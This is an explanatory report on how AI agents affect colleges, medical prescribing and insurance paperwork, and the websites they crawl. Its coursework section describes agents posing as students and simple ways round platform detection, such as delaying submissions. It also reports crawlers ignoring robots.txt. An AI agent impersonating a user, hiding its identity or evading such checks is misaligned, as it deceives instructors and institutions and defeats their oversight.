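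When agents do the coursework, a college's quizzes and essays lose value as signals, meaning observable evidence of an ability that a reader cannot see directly. An instructor who reads a good essay can no longer infer that the student can write one, and an employer who later reads the transcript has the same doubt. The instructor may also spend an evening writing feedback that no student will read. Unlike the appeals that flood the parking office, the number of submissions need not rise, because each student still submits one quiz and one essay.

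### What learning platforms can detect

When an agent logs in as a student, the platform receives a correct password and a series of clicks that may look much like the student's own. Companies that run these platforms can look for suspicious signs, such as how long someone spends on a task. Blackboard, one of the largest, recently acquired an app that learns how each student types and uses the pattern to check who wrote a piece of work. Several of the companies told the Times they have no fail-safe way to block agents.

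Each check has an obvious workaround. An agent can wait before submitting, and a student can type out an answer that a chatbot wrote on another device. Some colleges license versions of AI tools with stricter limits, but students can use personal accounts instead. In the newspaper's tests, none of ChatGPT, Gemini and the writing assistant Grammarly refused requests to write a student's paper.

Stricter detection also produces more false accusations. In a course with 300 students and 20 quizzes, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest submissions would produce about 60 false accusations even if every student were honest. MIT's committee heard that AI detection software is quite unreliable, that students fear wrongful accusations, and that policing AI use damages instructors' relationships with their classes. Instructors told the Times that administrators are often reluctant to punish students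 without firm proof.

### Whether agents should identify themselves

Some educators have asked AI companies to make agents identify themselves inside online courses. Professors could then see how students use agents and set different rules for different tasks. For example, a college might let an agent collect deadlines from the course calendar but block it from the quiz. If agents don't identify themselves, the college has to guess from behaviour on the platform whether a user is an agent, and may have to apply the same rule to both tasks.

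The companies have so far resisted. Perplexity, whose AI browser is popular with students, told the Times that limiting agents on learning platforms, or requiring them to identify themselves, "would put the student's privacy and security at risk." Google and OpenAI did not answer questions about agents posing as students, but said they were working with educators to protect learning.

Perplexity's privacy argument has some merit. A label could reveal which software a student uses, and a college might treat it as evidence of cheating even when the agent was only helping a disabled student navigate the site. But the college already records what happens under the student's account, and a label could show that an agent is being used without naming the product or revealing the student's instructions. Perplexity also has a commercial reason to resist labels, because some students would switch to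 a browser that didn't identify its agent.

That possibility limits what self-identification could achieve, whatever technical form it took. It would help colleges manage students who follow the rules, and it would stop casual cheating if all the popular products complied, but a determined student could still find an agent that didn't identify itself.

### In-person exams and working students

The most reliable answer is to watch the student work. Kysar now requires in-person midterm and final exams in some of her classes and puts a paper dictionary at the front of the room. Even at universities that already hold exams, instructors cannot always verify that students take assessments without AI. Li and colleagues had to exclude 10 of 54 otherwise usable class terms from their analysis of learning for this reason, which they had not anticipated when they planned the study.

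For many online students, though, travelling to an exam defeats the purpose of studying online. Colleges spent two decades promoting online courses to people such as low-income working parents, who can watch a lecture after a shift but may lose pay or need childcare to sit an exam on a weekday morning. Marina Aminy, who runs the California Virtual Campus, a provider of online community college courses, suggests offering the same classroom exam on several days. This would help students fit the exam around work and childcare, but those who live far away would still have to make the trip.

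Supervising students over video saves them from travelling to an exam, but makes cheating easier than it is in person. Smart glasses can supply answers to someone working in a locked browser, and experts have warned that AI avatars can impersonate students on camera. Video supervision also brings legal duties in Europe. Constantin (2026) points out in *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets* that the EU's AI Act classes systems that monitor students during tests as high-risk and bans emotion recognition in education.

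Exams also have educational drawbacks. MIT's committee warns that giving them more weight gives students less reason to work through long problem sets and projects, and that a timed test leaves little room for careful thought. It recommends oral exams, portfolios, and take-home work followed by a conversation in class, all of which take staff time. A ten-minute conversation with each of 300 students takes 50 hours, and the committee accepts that its proposals may require more teaching assistants or smaller classes.

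For a course that counts towards a degree, one or two in-person exams, with a choice of dates and places, are probably worth the inconvenience, because online degrees are of little use to working students if employers stop trusting them. With those exams in place, colleges can police weekly work less. In an online statistics course at the City University of New York, students earned part of their participation grade by naming the "clearest" and "muddiest" idea in each unit and explaining why. An agent could write such a post in seconds, but students who earn credit for admitting confusion have less reason to use an agent.

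## Medical assistant agents: clinical decisions and paperwork

An agent that renews the wrong medicine can put a patient in hospital, whereas a student who hands a quiz to an agent mostly harms their own education. The law reserves many medical decisions for licensed professionals, so an agent can make one only if a professional signs off on it or the state grants an exception.

Medical agents do three kinds of work. Clinical actions change a patient's treatment, for example by renewing a prescription or ordering a blood test. Communication includes pre-appointment questions for patients, follow-up calls, and messages through a clinic's website. Administration is mostly the paperwork for getting paid: the codes that tell an insurer what a clinic did, requests for the insurer's approval, and appeals when it refuses. The table shows the usual position in the United States, with Utah's exception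 in the first row.

| Kind of action | What the agent can do alone | Who signs | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Normally nothing; in the later phases of Utah's pilot, renew a listed drug | A doctor, who in those later phases may not have seen the request | The company and possibly the doctor, but courts have not settled how malpractice law applies |
| Communication | Ask questions, send reminders, pass on answers | Often nobody | The clinic or company that runs the agent, and any clinician who relies on its notes |
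| Administration | Draft codes, requests and appeals; on the insurer's side, approve requests | The clinician or patient who submits the document | The clinic for a false bill, the insurer for a wrongful refusal |

Mistakes in paperwork can lead to clinical mistakes. If an intake agent doesn't ask a patient about a new medicine, a doctor who relies on its notes may make a bad decision.

### How Utah's pilot renews a prescription

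Utah lets an agent from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for long-term conditions. State and federal laws technically don't allow this, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its own requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, and it can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

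The agreement lists 192 drugs and supplements. Most are common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list also includes contraceptives and blood thinners, but leaves out controlled substances and injections. The agent can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

Suppose a woman in rural Utah takes lisinopril for high blood pressure, has no refills left and can't see a doctor for six weeks. She opens Doctronic's website, which must tell her that she is dealing with AI and how to complain to the state. An outside company checks her identity, and she uploads a photo of her pill bottle. The agent reads the label, checks that the name on it is hers, and looks up her prescription in Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription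 with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.

The agent then asks her why she takes lisinopril, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or allergies. It also asks what else she takes, to check for interactions, and whether she has had the blood tests the drug calls for. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, the agent approves the renewal. Otherwise, it refers her to a doctor. She can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can ask a Doctronic doctor about it. Each renewal costs $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

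How closely doctors check the agent depends on the phase of the pilot. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Press accounts describe the plan differently. Becker's Hospital Review reports a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be a much stricter test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company samples only 10% of cases. The state can amend the plan in writing.

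Even the full plan could miss rare harms. If the agent made a dangerous mistake once in every 500 renewals, there would be a 61% chance (0.998²⁵⁰) of seeing none in the first 250. After 1,250 renewals, that chance would fall to about 8%.

### The first five months

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. For every 1,000 requests, that is 720 recommended renewals and 280 referrals.

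| The agent's decision | What doctors concluded | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second doctor agreed with the agent | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor agreed on the information available | 22 |
| Refer to a doctor | Referral was appropriate | 193 |
| Refer to a doctor | Referral was overly cautious | 87 |

The agreement rate is 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either doctor approved it, but this gives the agent two chances to pass. The first doctor's rate of 91% is fairer. Some disagreement is expected, though, since doctors also disagree with one another.

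The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has started an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare. The company's doctors judged each case on the information the agent had gathered, so they could catch a bad conclusion but could not easily notice a symptom the agent had never asked about. Their agreement with the agent is also weak evidence of what happened to patients afterwards. The best evidence on that is the state's update at about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave had found potential vulnerabilities, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

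The needless referrals also matter, because each one sends a patient back to the wait that the pilot is meant to shorten. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state welcomes caution in a new system and sees no urgent need to reduce it. Keeping the system cautious seems right while the number of cases is small, since tuning it to make fewer needless referrals could also eliminate some necessary ones.

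### What a doctor would know that the agent does not

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned of the agreement only after it had taken effect. In April it called for the pilot's immediate suspension, arguing that a renewal is a chance to reassess the patient and adjust the dose. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who comes in for a renewal and may mention a headache or a rash, which the clinician has to determine whether the drug caused. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still reviewing every decision. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the Board to press for strong safeguards.

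Much of the dispute is about medical records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not her kidney function, her blood pressure readings or a hospital's note that she should stop taking one of those drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state considered requiring access to such records but decided against it, partly because ordinary renewals often happen without them. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own file, and a doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little review of each one.

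The Office accepts that these comparisons have limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, an emergency doctor can examine her, and past records matter most in long-term illness. The Office recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, let them decline both, and record their reasons for declining.

One of its reasons was that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement might exclude the people the pilot is supposed to help. But under the strict option, patients without records could have taken the free video appointment. The requirement would have excluded only patients who refused or couldn't attend that appointment, and there are probably far fewer of them.

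The Office also argued that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the same memo describes kidney tests as relevant. The memo also proposes requiring current laboratory results for patients on certain blood thinners or chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. It proposes asking set questions about bleeding before each blood thinner renewal and removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. These are sensible precautions, but they weaken the argument that the original list had already dealt with the problem.

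The doctor who first prescribed the drug also gets no alert when Doctronic renews it, and Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell the doctor, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The renewal does appear in Surescripts, where the doctor can look it up.

The state weighs these risks against the harm from missed medicines, which it puts at about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. That estimate covers every reason for missing a dose, including cost and forgetfulness. Faster renewals can prevent only the deaths caused by a prescription running out, and the pilot has not yet measured how many patients would otherwise have gone without their medicine.

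### Who is liable for a bad renewal

Utah promised not to discipline Doctronic for practising without a licence, as long as the company follows the agreement. The state gave similar protection to doctors who serve only as the named prescriber and never deal with the patient. A prescription can therefore carry the name of a doctor who made no decision about it. Patients can still sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the agent to the same standard as a physician.

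Doctronic's own terms of service were less generous, stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capping each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memo, the state proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. Even with these changes, a patient's chances in court are hard to predict. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not worked out who is responsible, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them.

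### Where the pilot stands

Seven months after the partnership began, the pilot was still in its first phase, and a doctor was approving every renewal. The published results therefore cover only renewals that the agent recommended and a doctor decided on. They don't show how well the agent works when nobody checks renewals in advance, although early news reports described the programme as working without doctors. The initial 12-month term ended in October 2026, so any later renewals depend on the extension.

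Utah has approved other agents. One, from Legion Health, renews some psychiatric medicines and must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that the state announced on 5 October 2026. August AI will renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor physiotherapy, and Nolla Health will prescribe certain acne medicines.

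Nolla's agent goes further than Doctronic's because it can choose a treatment instead of continuing one that a doctor chose. Mello had warned that accepting one use of medical AI quickly leads to a much larger role than anyone planned. Like Doctronic's pilot, the new ones start under clinicians' review, but the state approved them before any results on unsupervised renewals from Doctronic's pilot had been published.

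### A study that measured errors

The Utah results have no comparison group. A larger study from Kenya has one, though it tested a system that only advised clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics that the company Penda Health runs. Some clinicians had a tool called AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and others worked without it. The tool read the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. After a red signal, the clinician had to look at the advice before going on, but could reject it.

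Independent doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

OpenAI helped run the study. The raters worked from written notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. How Penda introduced the tool also mattered. Clinicians at first left many red warnings unresolved, and did better after Penda coached them and tracked their use of the tool. A clinician who examines the patient can ignore bad advice, a protection that is lost when an agent acts alone.

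### Notes and billing codes

Doctors use AI far more widely for paperwork than for clinical decisions. An ambient scribe listens to an appointment and writes the medical note, which the clinician checks and signs. Many doctors report that scribes reduce burnout, according to Straight Arrow News, but insurers and regulators worry that scribes also raise bills by recording more diagnoses and more complex care.

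A higher bill does not prove that the note is wrong, because a hurried doctor may have left out work that the clinic was entitled to charge for. To check the note, the insurer would have to compare it with the visit itself, but it usually has only the note.

### Prior authorisation and appeals

Prior authorisation is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. Suppose a doctor orders a scan for a patient's back pain. The clinic sends the insurer the diagnosis, a code for the scan and notes showing that the patient has already tried physiotherapy. The insurer compares these with its criteria and approves the scan, asks for more information or refuses. If the insurer refuses, the patient or the clinic can appeal to it, and often then to an independent reviewer.

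Insurers automated parts of their reviews before language models were common. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong of ProPublica reported in 2023 that the insurer Cigna had used software to pick out claims for refusal, which its doctors then signed in batches. Over two months, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. These claims were for care that patients had already received, but the case shows that a doctor's signature may be poor evidence of a careful review. A California law in force since 2025 requires a licensed professional to make any refusal on medical grounds, but it sets no minimum time for the review.

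In January 2026, the federal Medicare programme began its own trial in six states, in which technology companies use AI to review requests for certain treatments. The companies' pay depends partly on how much spending they prevent. Clinicians must confirm refusals, but the companies still have a financial reason to look for grounds to refuse.

A clinic or patient appealing an insurer's refusal can use an agent to read the refusal letter, find the criterion the insurer applied, pull evidence such as physiotherapy dates from the patient's record and draft the appeal. Free services such as Fight Health Insurance already draft appeal letters for patients. The clinic or patient still has to check the facts, because whoever submits the appeal is responsible for its claims.

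The best figures on refusals come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover about half of Americans on Medicare. The health research organisation KFF found that these plans made 49.8 million prior authorisation decisions in 2023 and wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests (6.4%). Patients and clinics appealed only 11.7% of the refusals (roughly 370,000), but 81.7% of those appeals (roughly 300,000) succeeded at least in part.

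Agents could change these numbers by making it easier to appeal. If everyone appealed, the plans would receive more than eight times as many appeals. A smaller share would probably succeed, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal now, but even a much lower success rate would get many patients treatment they now go without. Some of the added appeals would therefore be justified complaints that patients don't currently file.

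Appeals were already becoming more common before agents were widely available. People appealed 7.5% of refusals in 2019 and 11.7% in 2023. The number of decisions also rose over that period, from about 37 million to nearly 50 million, mostly because more people joined the plans. The figures do not record who or what drafted an appeal, so a further rise would not by itself show that agents had caused it.

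Changes in waiting times are just as hard to attribute to agents. Since January 2026, federal rules have given Medicare Advantage plans seven days to decide most non-urgent requests, down from 14, so waiting times may fall whether or not AI helps. To measure the effect of agents, an insurer would have to compare refusals and waiting times for similar requests that clinics prepared with and without them. Clinics might gain most from using agents on the first request, because a complete request for the back scan, with the physiotherapy dates, may never need an appeal.

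## What agents do to the websites they read

Before an agent can draft an insurance appeal, it has to read the insurer's criteria, a page on how to appeal, and perhaps a medical society's guidelines. The society's staff don't have to decide anything about the patient and may not even notice the visit, but the society pays for the server that receives every request and sends back the web pages.

### How one question becomes dozens of requests

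A person looking for early recordings of Finnish folk songs might try two library catalogues and open five pages. An AI assistant given the same task runs several searches and opens the results that look useful. If one of them mentions an archive in Helsinki, the assistant searches for the archive too, and continues until it has enough for an answer. In IBM's *The web’s top user?*, Sandi Besen, a research engineer at the company, says that when someone looks something up through a research agent, "it's hitting, like, 20 searches." If the agent opened three pages after each search, it would request 60 pages instead of the person's five.

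Many of the searches go to a search engine's index of pages that a crawler has already collected, rather than directly to the websites. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages in bulk, for search or for training AI models, rather than in response to a user's request. A library's website may get visits from crawlers long before anyone asks about Finnish songs, and then from an assistant that fetches a few pages to answer the question. If the user wants to reserve a recording, the site may also get a visit from an agentic browser, a web browser in which an AI agent clicks, types and logs in for the user.

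### Why a catalogue search costs more than a web page

A library's web page of opening hours is the same for everyone, so the server can build it once, store it in a cache, and send copies to the next thousand visitors with almost no work. Caching rarely helps with a catalogue search, because the next search will probably use different words. The server has to look up each word among perhaps millions of records, rank the matches, check which items are on the shelf and build a page of results. If a cached page took one millisecond of processor time and a search took 200, then in a second one processor could send 1,000 cached pages or answer five searches.

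Crawlers make many of these resource-intensive requests. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025) is a study from the GLAM-E Lab, a joint project of the University of Exeter and New York University that works with galleries, libraries, archives and museums. It reports that a person usually looks at an object in an online collection for six to eight seconds, then follows one link or leaves. A crawler tries to download every version of every image and follows all the links at once.

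In a catalogue, many of those links are filters. If users can filter a search by ten languages, ten decades and five formats, and can leave any filter unset, that search has 11 × 11 × 6 = 726 versions. Few people would look at more than two or three, but a crawler that follows every link may request them all.

Caching also helps less with ordinary pages when crawlers read them. People mostly want the same popular pages, so a cached copy is usually ready, but crawlers also read obscure ones. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, caches popular pages close to readers and serves the rest from its core data centre at greater expense. In April 2025 it attributed 65% of this most expensive traffic to bots, according to Weinberg.

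More than half of the crawling by bots that Cloudflare considers legitimate goes to pages that have not changed since the last visit, according to Cloudflare figures reported by the marketing news site PPC Land. Cloudflare delivers and protects pages for more than 20% of the web.

### What the traffic figures count

Bots include every program that requests pages, from search crawlers to hacking tools, so bot counts cover much more than AI agents. In June 2026, Cloudflare announced that bots had overtaken people in web traffic. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives Cloudflare's figure and cites an analyst who warns that there is no standard way to measure bot traffic. *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (TechnologyChecker, 2026) draws a much lower figure from Cloudflare's own data. The table below adds estimates from Thales (2026), a French security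 company, and from Fastly, a Cloudflare competitor whose count appears in *Bots account for 29% of web traffic in Q3 2025, report says* (The Manila Times, 2026).

| Whose data | What they count | Period | Share from bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Requests for web pages | June 2026 | 57.5% |
| Cloudflare | All requests, including images and scripts | June 2026 | 34.8% |
| Thales | Traffic to websites and applications it protects | 2025 | Over 53% |
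| Fastly | Web traffic | July to September 2025 | 29% |

The two Cloudflare figures are compatible because a person's browser requests a page's images, fonts and scripts as well as its text, while a crawler may take only the text. The June figures imply that people made about two and a half times as many requests per page as bots did. The higher figure is probably the better guide to a server's workload, since building a page usually takes more work than sending a stored image. But it does not mean that bots make up most of the internet's traffic.

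Cloudflare has not always made this distinction clear in its publications. In *Cloudflare Radar Special Report*, Weiss (2026) reported that bots made 30.5% of all requests and more than half of page requests in early 2026. In July, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear wrote only that more than half of internet traffic was not human, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*.

Rynne Whitnah, who works on AI partnerships and technology at IBM, said on the company's podcast that the figure needs "a lot of asterisks". She said search crawlers and other bots had, in a sense, outnumbered people for a long time. Google also stores copies of some pages and delivers them itself, which can hide human readers from the count. And if one person's question now produces dozens of requests, as Besen's point about research agents suggests, the share from bots can rise while just as many people use the web.

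A change in how traffic is classified can also look like a change in behaviour. TechnologyChecker found that the share of traffic Cloudflare classifies as bots jumped by about two percentage points in the United States, Germany and Singapore on the same day, 24 September 2026. A new way of labelling traffic is a more likely cause than a sudden arrival of bots in all three countries.

### Crawlers far outnumber agents

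The largest growth figure comes from HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), which found that traffic from agents and agentic browsers rose by 7,851% in 2025, to nearly 80 times its previous level. But the starting level was very low, and in December agents still made up only 1.7% of the AI traffic the company observed. Training crawlers accounted for 67.5% over the year, though the company's monthly figures, which fell from about 90% in January to 74% in December, suggest a higher share. Nearly all the rest came from programs that fetch current information for AI products, such as prices or news for an assistant's answer.

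Even agents mostly read, with about 77% of their requests going to product and search pages and 2.3% to checkout pages. So by the end of 2025, only about four in every 10,000 AI requests were from agents to checkout pages. More than 95% of the AI traffic went to shops, media companies and travel sites, which may partly reflect who buys protection from HUMAN Security. The company's data are a poor guide to the AI traffic that a library or public office receives.

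DataDome, another security company, counts crawlers as "AI agents", so its totals are easy to misread. It recorded nearly 25 billion AI requests between July and September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). Two Meta crawlers made 49.7% of them. One collects training data, and the other indexes pages so that Meta's assistant can give up-to-date answers, according to DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026). A year earlier, Meta generated about 60% of AI crawler traffic on Fastly's network, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

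Agentic browsers made 58.2 million requests on DataDome's network in September 2026, nearly five times the August figure but only about 0.7% of an average month's AI requests that quarter. A third of the agentic browser requests came from Muse, a personal agent from Meta that became fully available on 22 September and runs its browser on a cloud computer. In a sample of Muse's traffic, about 7% of requests went to pages with forms. Those requests could matter more to a parking office than billions of crawler visits, because a completed form can give a clerk work to do.

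Cloudflare's data also show far more crawling than requests made for users. TechnologyChecker attributed 47.6% of AI crawling in the third quarter of 2026 to training and only 3.7% to requests made for a user. Another 38.9% came from crawlers with mixed purposes, some of which may also serve users. The exact split is uncertain because Cloudflare had recently relabelled a lot of search crawling as training.

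These counts miss some traffic of both kinds. An agentic browser can look like an ordinary browser, and many crawlers do not identify themselves. Digiday's *Media Briefing* describes a hidden scraping business much larger than the declared one. Some programs also falsely use a known crawler's name. But to match Meta's two crawlers, agentic browsers would have to make about 70 requests that DataDome misses for each one it counts, so small errors would not close the gap.

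Agent traffic has not grown steadily. Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, found that agent traffic fell in nearly every industry after the big online sales of November 2025, while AI bot traffic overall rose by 42%.

All these companies sell tools to block or manage bots, so they benefit when website owners worry about automated traffic. Cloudflare's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 39% higher than a year earlier, according to Observer. The companies' own data show that agents are a low share of traffic, and this is more convincing than the growth rates they advertise because it makes their warnings less alarming. Most AI traffic in 2025 and 2026 was crawling, and a small but fast-growing part came from agents that act on websites.

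### Libraries and museums under load

Public collections have some of the clearest evidence of damage. In April 2025, Weinberg sent a survey to mailing lists for people who work with technology in libraries, museums and archives. Of the 43 institutions that replied, 39 had seen a recent rise in traffic, and 27 of those 39 attributed it at least partly to bots collecting AI training data. Another seven thought bots might be responsible. Institutions with problems were probably more likely to reply, so the survey cannot show how common the problem is. Many respondents had to infer a bot's purpose from its behaviour.

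Extra traffic does little harm until a server nears its limit. A site that normally uses 20% of its capacity can handle twice as many visits without readers noticing, but at 90% or 100% its pages may slow down or stop loading.

One respondent's server was running at less than 25% of its capacity until shortly before 12:20, when bots pushed it to 100%. Staff restarted it, but it went straight back to 100% when it came online at about 12:37, because the requests were still arriving. By 12:55 the bots had gone and the load was back to normal. Another collection gets about 500 visits on an ordinary day and around 10,000 on roughly one day a month. A national museum might not notice 10,000 visits, but a small collection has little reason to pay all month for twenty times its usual capacity.

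In November 2024, the library catalogue of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill received about 15 searches containing the words "Finnish" and "music". On 4 December alone it received 11,329, from thousands of internet addresses. A university catalogue could probably handle that average of one search every eight seconds, but the total load was presumably much larger, since these searches were for only one pair of words.

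Bots also distort the visitor numbers that institutions report to their boards. One respondent counted a million visits in March 2025, then cut the figure to 125,000 after filtering out suspected bots. Other institutions missed the bot traffic because common tools such as Google Analytics leave out known bots, and learned of it only when users wrote to complain that the collection was offline.

Some institutions detected bots but saw no meaningful effect on their service. At others, one small part of a collection failed while the rest kept working, as when bots discovered a semi-private archive that normally had a handful of visitors a day. An open licence made no apparent difference to whether bots came, and many crawlers ignored robots.txt, the file where site owners ask bots to stay away from certain pages.

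Libraries were still warning about AI bots in November 2026. Head Topics' *University libraries warn AI data-scraping bots are overwhelming services* (2026) summarises a television interview with Peter Lewis, a computer scientist at Ontario Tech University. He said AI bots often run complex queries, which can overload a library's servers so much that someone has to bring the site back up. The article's only traffic figure is the one from North Carolina, so the article is evidence that the problem has persisted, but not that it has grown.

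The same article reports that the University of Victoria in Canada will block autonomous AI agents from its information systems. Banning agents would not by itself stop the bulk crawlers that scrape library catalogues, though it may be sensible for other reasons.

### When the reader never arrives

For nearly 30 years, websites had a good reason to tolerate crawlers. A site let a search engine crawl its pages and in return received visitors, who brought in money through advertisements or subscriptions (Conroy, *Making AI search smarter*). An AI answer can leave the site with neither visitors nor money, because the reader may be satisfied with the answer and never open the page. An agent that does open the page does not click on advertisements (Shilovsky, 2026, *Cloudflare*).

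If a local newspaper's guide to contesting parking fines carries two advertisements that each earn $10 per thousand views, 1,000 readers bring in $20. If 400 of those readers get the answer from an assistant instead, the newspaper earns $12. It also has to serve the assistant's requests. Each request uses bandwidth and adds to the site's logging and delivery costs, according to TechRadar's *Meta’s AI bots drain publisher pockets with 9 billion Q2 2026 requests* (2026).

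One common measure of how far the exchange of content for visitors has broken down is the number of pages a company crawls for each visitor it sends to a website. In the third quarter of 2026, TechnologyChecker put this ratio at 1,083 for Perplexity, 988 for Anthropic, 309 for OpenAI and 4.9 for Google.

Anthropic's ratio was 5,143 only a quarter earlier, so a single figure is weak evidence of how a company behaves over time. The method counts a visitor only when the browser reports which site the person came from, so it misses people who follow a link from an app that does not report this. Most pages that a crawler collects for training would not have had a human reader at that moment, so a ratio of 988 does not mean that websites lost 987 readers.

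AI companies that crawl websites heavily do not always send them many visitors. Meta's two crawlers made 9.1 billion requests on DataDome's network in the second quarter of 2026, but Meta sent almost no visitors back. ChatGPT accounted for 80–88% of visitors from AI tools. It fetched 6% fewer pages to answer users' questions than in the previous quarter, but sent 17% more visitors.

Counting human visits over time is a better way to measure lost readers. Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic fell by as much as 40% in less than a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories of website. According to Observer, the affected categories include retail, software and financial services, where visits also depend on what people want to buy. To isolate the effect of AI, Cloudflare would have to compare similar websites whose readers differ in how likely they are to see AI answers.

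News publishers report the same trend. In *Bots outnumber humans online*, a broadcast by the American network NPR, Ma and Wong attribute a fall in visits to publishers, including NPR itself, to AI summaries that people read without clicking through. They give no figure for the decline. Publishers have probably lost readers to AI answers, but these sources do not establish how many.

Google's decisions probably matter more to publishers than those of any chatbot company. Google supplies about 88% of the visits that reach websites through links elsewhere, according to Weiss and colleagues, and it increasingly answers questions on its own pages. If Google sent 14% fewer visitors, websites would lose about as many visits as they get from all other such links combined. Publishers cannot easily keep their pages out of Google's answers, because Google uses the same crawler for search and AI, and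 blocking it would mean losing search visitors too.

Some publishers have begun to charge crawlers for access. Whitnah expects more of them to put their best work behind paywalls, which would protect their income but leave less for people to read for free.

The loss of visitors affects public institutions differently. A library has no advertising income to lose, but it has to pay for more server capacity out of a fixed budget. A parking office may even gain, since a driver who gets the right deadline from an assistant doesn't need to phone. But if the assistant gives the wrong deadline, the driver may file a late appeal that a clerk will have to deal with.

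## Why cheaper submissions overload institutions

Agents make it easier to file appeals with the parking office, but the office still takes as long to decide each one. Economics can help explain who files as a result, how long they wait, and how much the office can still learn from their appeals.

### Who files when filing gets cheaper

In the simplest economic model, a person files when *pB* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of success, *B* is the benefit and *c* is the burden of filing, including time and worry. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) use this model in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* to explain why agents could increase demand for public services. They accept that individuals often depart from the model, for example because of stigma, but say it often describes a whole population well.

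A driver with a $60 fine and a 50% chance of winning an appeal has an expected gain of $30 from appealing. If the paperwork takes an evening that she values at $40, she pays the fine despite her good case. If an agent cuts that cost to $3, she appeals, and so does a driver with the same fine and only a 10% chance of winning, whose expected gain is $6.

Suppose the city fines 1,000 drivers $60 each. 200 of them have strong cases, with a 70% chance of winning an appeal, and 800 have weak cases, with a 10% chance. The cost of appealing is spread evenly among drivers, from almost nothing to $60. Agents then cut each driver's cost to a tenth of what it was.

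| Cost of appealing | Appeals with strong cases | Appeals with weak cases | All appeals | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $60 | 140 | 80 | 220 | 106 |
| Up to $6 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 220 |

The office receives four and a half times as many appeals, and the success rate falls from 48% to 22%. But twice as many drivers win, including some with strong cases who would previously have given up.

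Weak appeals increase more in this example because the cost had been deterring 90% of the drivers with weak cases and only 30% of those with strong ones. The economist Gans similarly argues that the cost of producing content mostly kept out bad material, so cheaper production with AI lets in more bad material than good. Strong appeals would increase more at a service where most of the people who gave up had strong cases.

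Agents can also increase *p* or *B*, for example by finding evidence the driver had overlooked. Companies that file claims for other people for a share of the money have a particular reason to use agents, since a small saving on each claim adds up over thousands of claims. Even small conveniences can increase demand. Schmitz and colleagues cite a Boston app for requesting city services that led to 33% more reports.

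### A magazine that closed to new stories

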